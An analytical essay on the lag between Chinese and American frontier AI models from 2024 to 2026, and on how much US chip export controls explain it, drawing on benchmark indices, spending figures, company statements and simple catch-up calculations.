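The next table gives the lags in months. The Artificial Analysis column combines Raschka's figures with those of the open-source tracker, which uses a different Artificial Analysis index. The Epoch AI figure for December 2025 was calculated above.

| Date | Chinese model | Artificial Analysis's scores | Epoch AI's index | CAISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First to pass GPT-4 | – | 14 | – |
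| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 9.8 | – | – |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 | – | – |
| December 2025 | Qwen3-Max | – | 8.5 | – |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.2 | – | 8 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | – | 6 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 3.1 | – | – |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 | – | – |

The lag shrank considerably between 2023 and early 2025. Since then it has risen and fallen by a few months with each release, and the evidence for a further trend is mixed. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a minimum of four. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025. For open-weight models from any country, Epoch AI calculated an average lag of three months in its October 2025 analysis and four months in its early 2026 analysis.

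In hacking, the lag did shrink. UK AISI estimated it at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026, and says it has stayed about the same since. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's hacking index in October.

To stay the same number of months behind, Chinese developers must improve as fast as American ones, and the Americans have sped up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026. That is 20 points above Gemini 3 Pro, the leader a year earlier, whereas the previous pace was 14 points a year. A four-month lag equalled about five points at the old pace and equals nearly seven at the new one, so the score gap can grow while the lag in months stays the same.

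### Models that the comparisons miss

All these lags are measured by public release dates, but American developers have stronger unreleased models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached a given score earlier in private. The true lag is longer than the public one only if American developers hold their models back for longer than Chinese developers do. If Anthropic tested a model for three months before release and Moonshot tested its own for one, the true lag would be two months longer.

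The measured lag can depend heavily on the starting date. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 has similarly strong skills at building complete attacks, five months after that announcement. A comparison of only generally available models would exclude Mythos Preview and could find a shorter lag.

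Leaving out closed Chinese models has the opposite effect, because the best Chinese model may not be an open one. In 2025 the omission made almost no difference. The closed Qwen3-Max scored 145.28 on Epoch AI's index, and an open Alibaba model from two months earlier had scored 145.26. Qwen4-Max could change that if it is as good as Alibaba claims.

American open-weight models can also distort the figures. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed frontier in July 2024, when Chinese models were much further behind, so an open-weight average that includes it makes China look closer than it was. By December 2026 the positions had reversed, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, nearly three months more than K3.1 Pro.

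## How much have the chip controls slowed Chinese AI?

By most measures, the best Chinese models of 2026 came out two to eight months after American models of similar ability. The chip controls caused some of that delay. They may also have had effects that a comparison of the best models can't show, such as leaving Chinese developers with fewer chips for experiments, less capacity to serve customers, or higher costs.

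Chinese companies talked about these problems fairly openly in 2026, though usually to potential investors. It is harder to work out what would have happened without the controls.

### How much less computing does China have?

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips available to Chinese companies, because some are smuggled and others are rented abroad. Spending is easier to trace. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026) surveyed 13 Chinese companies and projects that they will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure this year. That is about 17% of its estimate for American datacentre investment, which is about $800 billion.

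The gap in computing is probably wider, because Chinese companies mostly can't buy the chips that do the most work per dollar. The price comparison by Del Sozzo and colleagues implies that a B300 costs about 1.4 times as much as an H200. It does 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic, or about 1.8 times as much per dollar. If American companies bought only B300s and Chinese companies bought only H200s, China would get

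17% ÷ 1.8 ≈ 10%

as much new computing as the United States. This is crude, since both countries buy a mixture of chips and spend part of the money on buildings and power. It also covers only one year's purchases. For clusters that already existed in early 2025, Epoch AI found about 75% of the computing power in the United States and 15% in China, but its data covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips.

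The largest known Chinese and US clusters differ by less than the national totals do. ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would be as fast as about 83,000 H100s, while xAI's Colossus 1 has more than 200,000 accelerators. Inside China, judging by the length of Meituan's training run, the company's 50,000 domestic chips did no more work than about 8,500 H800s would have.

### What DeepSeek's founder told investors

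The most detailed account of the shortage comes from a leak. On 20 May 2026, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek spoke to investors for almost four hours, and a transcript spread online in July. The Chinese business site that published it, in 虎嗅's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), warned that speech-recognition software had produced the text and that DeepSeek hadn't confirmed it. However, investors in the company told a Chinese newspaper that the transcript was genuine, according to 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*

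According to 虎嗅's summary, Liang said that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 H-class Nvidia chips, roughly a tenth of what the American leaders had. He attributed even the talent gap to a lack of computing, which gives Chinese researchers fewer chances to run experiments. Other summaries give different numbers. *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that he put the lag at 12 to 18 months, with a twentieth of the computing, while *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives a lag of six to 18 months.

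凤凰网财经's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) reports that Liang also said DeepSeek's chips don't allow it to train models bigger than its present ones. This can't be a strict limit, because at 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100s could pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro in two weeks, or a model needing ten times the compute in under five months. But to train the bigger model, DeepSeek would have to stop most of its experiments and find other chips to serve its customers.

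Some research needs very few chips. In the same talk, Liang said that work on step-by-step reasoning mainly takes ideas, according to 凤凰网科技. That fits Barnett's finding that researchers developed many important innovations on little hardware. Both suggest that the shortage of experiments is less serious for developing early ideas than for testing them at full scale.

Liang was raising money at the time. DeepSeek's first outside funding round closed in June and raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, according to 崔. Telling investors that the company lacks chips rather than talent is a good way to persuade them that money will help. But he was speaking privately, and the leak embarrassed him. DeepSeek suspended its next funding round afterwards (Stanciuc, 2026, *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*). I'd give his remarks more weight than a conference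 speech, but the exact figures less.

### Tencent expects a delay in training

Tencent provides the clearest example of the controls slowing a particular model. On 18 November 2026, two days after the US government released its rule on remote access, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts on a call that the next version of the company's Hunyuan model would take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China," he said (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a Chinese technology blogger's account of the call, reports that some computing contracts Tencent had prepaid have also ended.

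Lau didn't say how long the delay would be. A company that expects a disappointing model might also want to blame an outside cause, though executives can get into legal trouble for misleading shareholders.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, was more guarded the next day, saying it was too early to know how the rule would affect the Qwen models. He expected Alibaba's cloud revenue growth to slow from 53% in the latest quarter to between 30% and 45%, then recover by 2028. He also said that chips from T-Head, Alibaba's own chip division, could already train "ultra-large-scale" models. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so Wu had a reason to praise its chips. Alibaba also thought the rule could affect its datacentre plans abroad, according to Chan (2026) in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

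### Is there enough computing for customers?

Tencent's executives said the new rule wouldn't affect inference. The company's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said it could serve its models on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips, according to Ganglani.

That claim sounds doubtful next to another figure from the call. Tencent's AI assistant for office work, WorkBuddy, processes more than 100 trillion tokens a day, according to 卫夕指北. For a model with 50 billion active parameters, at two operations per parameter for each token, this would take

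2 × (50 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^12) = 10^25 FLOP a day,

about as much as pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro every day. It would keep 290,000 H100s busy at 40% utilisation. But an office assistant rereads the same documents and instructions constantly, so most of its input can come from a cache. If Tencent could reuse 97% of the tokens, as DeepSeek does with its input, about 9,000 H100s would be enough. Inference usually runs at lower utilisation than this, and other companies run some of the models in WorkBuddy, so the real number could be quite different. Mitchell's claim is at least plausible.

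Chinese developers were in a worse position at the start of 2026. At a conference in Beijing in January, Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said that serving customers used most of the team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, said at the same event that the gap with the United States might be widening. Zhipu limited sales of its coding subscription that month because it was short of computing power, and raised the price in February.

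More Chinese chips became available during 2026, and they suit inference better than training. This could explain why Tencent was much more relaxed in November than Lin was in January. The companies' circumstances also differ. Zhipu, for example, is much smaller than Tencent.

Rationing doesn't prove that the export controls are responsible. No export control stops Anthropic from buying chips, yet it introduced weekly usage limits in 2025 because a few customers used Claude so heavily. Demand for AI has grown faster than many companies can add hardware.

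DeepSeek's pricing is also ambiguous. Liang told investors that the company had set a high price for V4 because it feared too much demand, then cut it to a quarter, according to 凤凰网财经. The high initial price looks like rationing, but the cut suggests that DeepSeek had more than enough capacity or had made the model cheaper to run. Liang added that further cuts would hardly increase use, which suggests that customers were not waiting for access.

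### Who pays the extra cost?

Working around the controls costs money, whether a developer buys extra H20s or pays for the electricity to run Huawei's systems. Yet *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reports that Chinese companies compete hard on price.

Shareholders bear much of the cost instead. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that revenue from the AI laboratories covers less than 8% of this year's infrastructure spending by the companies Rhodium surveyed. 卫夕指北 reports that Tencent lost 15.2 billion yuan on new AI products in a single quarter. Price competition and early investment would cause losses even without chip controls, and American AI companies have also spent far ahead of their revenue, so the restrictions account for only part of this cost.

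### Would China have trailed anyway?

A shortage of money is the strongest rival explanation. Private investment in Chinese AI was $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States, according to Stanford. That 23-fold difference exaggerates the gap, because large Chinese companies also pay for AI with profits from their other businesses and the state invests through its own funds. But revenue is also low, with all of China's AI models together earning about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic reported. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, thinks finance will "probably" matter more than chips in the long run.

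Tencent's recent history suggests that chips were a tighter limit than money in 2025. Tencent had plenty of cash, but its capital spending fell because it had trouble buying AI chips, according to Rhodium Group. Alibaba, which could make its own chips and had better access to foreign datacentres, didn't suffer the same fall. Chip supplies improved in 2026, and Tencent's third-quarter spending was more than six times as high as a year earlier, by Ganglani's figures. Rising demand for AI contributed to this, but a company limited mainly by money wouldn't have increased its spending that much as soon as it could buy more chips.

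Tencent is now running into the other limit, which is money. At the end of June it had 58.2 billion yuan more cash than debt. Three months later it had 13.7 billion yuan more debt than cash, largely because it had paid for computing in advance. Combined free cash flow at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Rhodium Group found a similar cash squeeze at the big American companies, but they can raise more by selling bonds. The Chinese companies depend on bank loans and the stock market, where the STAR 50 index of Chinese technology shares fell 43% between late July and November.

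The limits on chips and money affect each other. A company that can't get good chips may build less attractive models, earn less from them and raise less from investors. A study that treated low revenue as an entirely separate cause would therefore underestimate the effect of the controls.

Poor use of existing hardware is another cause. In *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, the Taipei journalist Amanda Liang (2026) reports that some of China's less advanced computing capacity sits idle while companies compete for the best chips. She blames incompatible software and poor coordination between owners and users. Better chips would make this matter less, but removing the controls wouldn't fix it.

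The history of the lag is also evidence that the controls didn't cause all of it. A Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 came out. For seven of those months, Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, which was almost as good for training as the H100. Much of that early lag must have come from a late start and less experience with very large models. The lag then shrank to well under a year while the US government tightened the rules.

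That doesn't show the controls had no effect. Chinese companies could still use chips they had bought before each new restriction, and smuggled and rented chips replaced some of the missing supply. Late starters also tend to catch up by copying. Without the controls, the lag might have shrunk faster or disappeared.

Comparing Chinese AI before and after a single rule change would be a better test of the controls' effect, but the rules changed often, and Beijing's own limits on H200 imports make the effect even harder to isolate.

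### From a computing gap to a delay in months

The catch-up formula converts a computing gap into a delay. The table applies it using Ho and colleagues' estimate that efficiency improves sixfold each year. It first holds the follower's computing fixed, then doubles it every year, which raises the yearly growth in effective compute from sixfold to twelvefold.

| Basis for the gap | Size of gap | Predicted lag, fixed computing (months) | Predicted lag, computing doubles yearly (months) |
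|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, against a 10^26 FLOP run | 5 times | 11 | 8 |
| AI infrastructure spending in 2026 | 5.8 times | 12 | 8 |
| Liang's "order of magnitude" | 10 times | 15 | 11 |
| Liang's "a twentieth" | 20 times | 20 | 14 |

Most of these predicted lags are longer than the measured lags of two to eight months. The shortest match the eight months that CAISI measured for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the predictions rest on so many assumptions that the match could easily be luck.

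Followers may improve faster than sixfold a year, which would partly explain the difference. At MIRI's upper estimate, a tenfold gap would cause a lag of only seven months.

The gap in training compute may also be smaller than it looks. American companies use many of their chips to serve customers rather than to train models, and Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. Moonshot may have used more computing than anyone outside the company knows, including chips in Thailand. Alternatively, Chinese models may be further behind than measured, because public tests overstate their abilities and American companies keep stronger models private.

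To find the controls' share of the lag, we also need to know how large the gap would have been without them. If the gap is k now and would otherwise have been k₀, then

share of the lag due to the controls = 1 − ln(k₀) ÷ ln(k).

The next table assumes that k is 10 and applies the result to a short and a long estimate of the lag.

| Gap without controls | Share due to controls | Months out of a 4-month lag | Months out of an 8-month lag |
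|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 times | 70% | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 3 times | 52% | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 22% | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The last row shows roughly what would happen if Chinese companies spent exactly what they spend now but could buy the same chips as American ones. The row above it assumes they would also have attracted more money. Equal computing power seems unlikely even without the controls, because American investors have put much more money into AI. So the controls probably account for between one and six months of the delay in China's best models.

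This range depends on its assumptions. If the gap today were 20-fold, the share in the last row would rise from 22% to 40%. The controls' share is smaller if secret methods or better data explain part of the American lead. The formula also assumes that both sides' algorithms improve at the same rate, so the share is larger if a shortage of experiments has slowed Chinese research year after year.

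### Did the controls backfire by forcing efficiency?

Liang's remarks to investors give some support to the idea that scarcity makes developers efficient. He said that large companies can solve problems by adding resources, while DeepSeek puts cost efficiency first, according to 凤凰网财经.

Alibaba and Tencent face the same export controls as DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimated that serving a model would cost them several times as much as it costs his company, according to Huxiu (虎嗅). He was praising his own engineers, so the exact comparison is doubtful. If he is even roughly right, the controls alone don't make a company efficient. DeepSeek is unusually efficient, and it would have had fewer chips than Alibaba even without the controls because it is a much smaller business.

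Kaplan's account of recent progress suggests that American developers also became more efficient, without being cut off from chips. Moonshot's efficiency improved from K2 to K3 no faster than the usual estimates for the field. Every developer saves money by using less computing, and even the richest American companies want more chips than they have.

A proper test of the controls' effect would compare similar developers with and without restrictions, but nobody seems to have found a good comparison group. Jin and colleagues found that research in China shifted towards saving compute, but this doesn't show that the controls made Chinese models more efficient.

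Even if scarcity did help, its benefits would have to outweigh the loss of the chips. A company with a tenth as many chips as its rivals must use them ten times as efficiently to keep up. On the less generous comparison, DeepSeek-V3 was about twice as efficient as the general trend would predict, and DeepSeek then published its methods for everyone to use.

Another version of the backfire claim is that the controls helped Chinese models gain influence abroad. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese scientists mention Chinese open models at similar rates in their papers. American patents, however, almost never mention Qwen or DeepSeek, though they often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers suspect that lawyers avoid naming Chinese models, so patents may understate how much American companies use them. Chinese models have clearly spread abroad, but China was promoting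 open source before the controls, and patents don't measure how much the controls contributed to that spread.

### Do the controls build up a rival chip industry?

Nvidia's main argument is that the controls push its Chinese customers to Huawei. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them "a failure" in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. That share has since fallen further, and Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter assumes no datacentre computing revenue from China (Chen, 2026, *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*). Chinese developers who have to learn Huawei's software may not return to Nvidia. Lau of Tencent likewise predicted that the November rule would "speed up" the Chinese chip industry.

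Nvidia's interest in selling chips to China doesn't make the argument wrong. Chinese chipmakers have become better at supporting new models. More than ten of them had their hardware ready for SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B on the day it came out in November, according to Chen in the state-run Global Times. But running a model whose name suggests 9 billion parameters is far easier than training one with a trillion, and Huawei still can't get enough high-bandwidth memory.

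The controls also can't explain all of Huawei's growth, since the Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022. Without the controls, it might still have pushed companies to buy Chinese chips, but they would probably have bought fewer because Nvidia's were better and easier to program.

A related argument is that losing Chinese customers leaves American companies with less money for research. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024) that American suppliers affected by export controls together lost about $130 billion in market value, and that their profits and employment also fell. But CSIS studied about thirty leading semiconductor companies in *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* (2024) and found no harm to innovation.

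The two results are compatible, because a company can lose sales and still protect its research budget. But thirty companies is a small sample, and chip research can take longer to produce results than the two years between the first AI chip controls and the study. The AI boom also brought chipmakers many other customers in that period, which could have hidden a loss caused by the controls. Neither study measures what happened to Chinese AI developers.

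### Do the controls just need more time?

Gregory Allen of CSIS, the computing researcher Lennart Heim and the Institute for Progress have defended the controls while criticising gaps in them. Their best argument is that the controls take effect slowly because chips stay useful for years. Chinese companies could train on A100s and H800s bought before the restrictions, so DeepSeek-V3 is weak evidence of what will happen once those chips are out of date. Smuggling and renting chips delayed the effect further. If more than a gigawatt of restricted chips reached China, as Nanos and colleagues believe, nobody has yet seen what well-enforced controls would do.

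Supporters of the chip controls can use this argument to defend them whatever the result, by crediting the controls for a long lag and blaming a short one on too little time or weak enforcement. After four years, they should say what evidence would change their minds.

The November 2026 rule offers a reasonable test. If it cuts off rented chips, and smuggling doesn't replace them, Chinese developers' computing power should grow more slowly than their American rivals'. In the extreme case where only the leader's computing power grows, tripling every year, the lag would lengthen by about seven months a year under the catch-up formula. A lag of still only four months at the end of 2027 would be hard to reconcile with that prediction, unless Chinese developers were still getting the chips.

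Heim has also argued that the controls matter more for how widely China can use AI than for how good its best model is. Training one impressive model takes a few thousand chips for a few months. Running millions of copies for businesses, researchers or an army takes far more chips, so a country's total computing power matters even if its best model is only slightly behind.

Current evidence doesn't show that the controls always limit the use of Chinese AI more than its ability. Lin's complaint in January supported that view, but Tencent said the opposite in November, when it expected trouble with training but not with inference. Chinese chips are good enough for many inference jobs, and the new rule targets the large foreign clusters that companies use for training.

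As AI does more of the research behind new models, a shortage of inference compute today could mean a worse model next year. A gap of two to eight months in late 2026 could therefore understate how much the controls will eventually matter.
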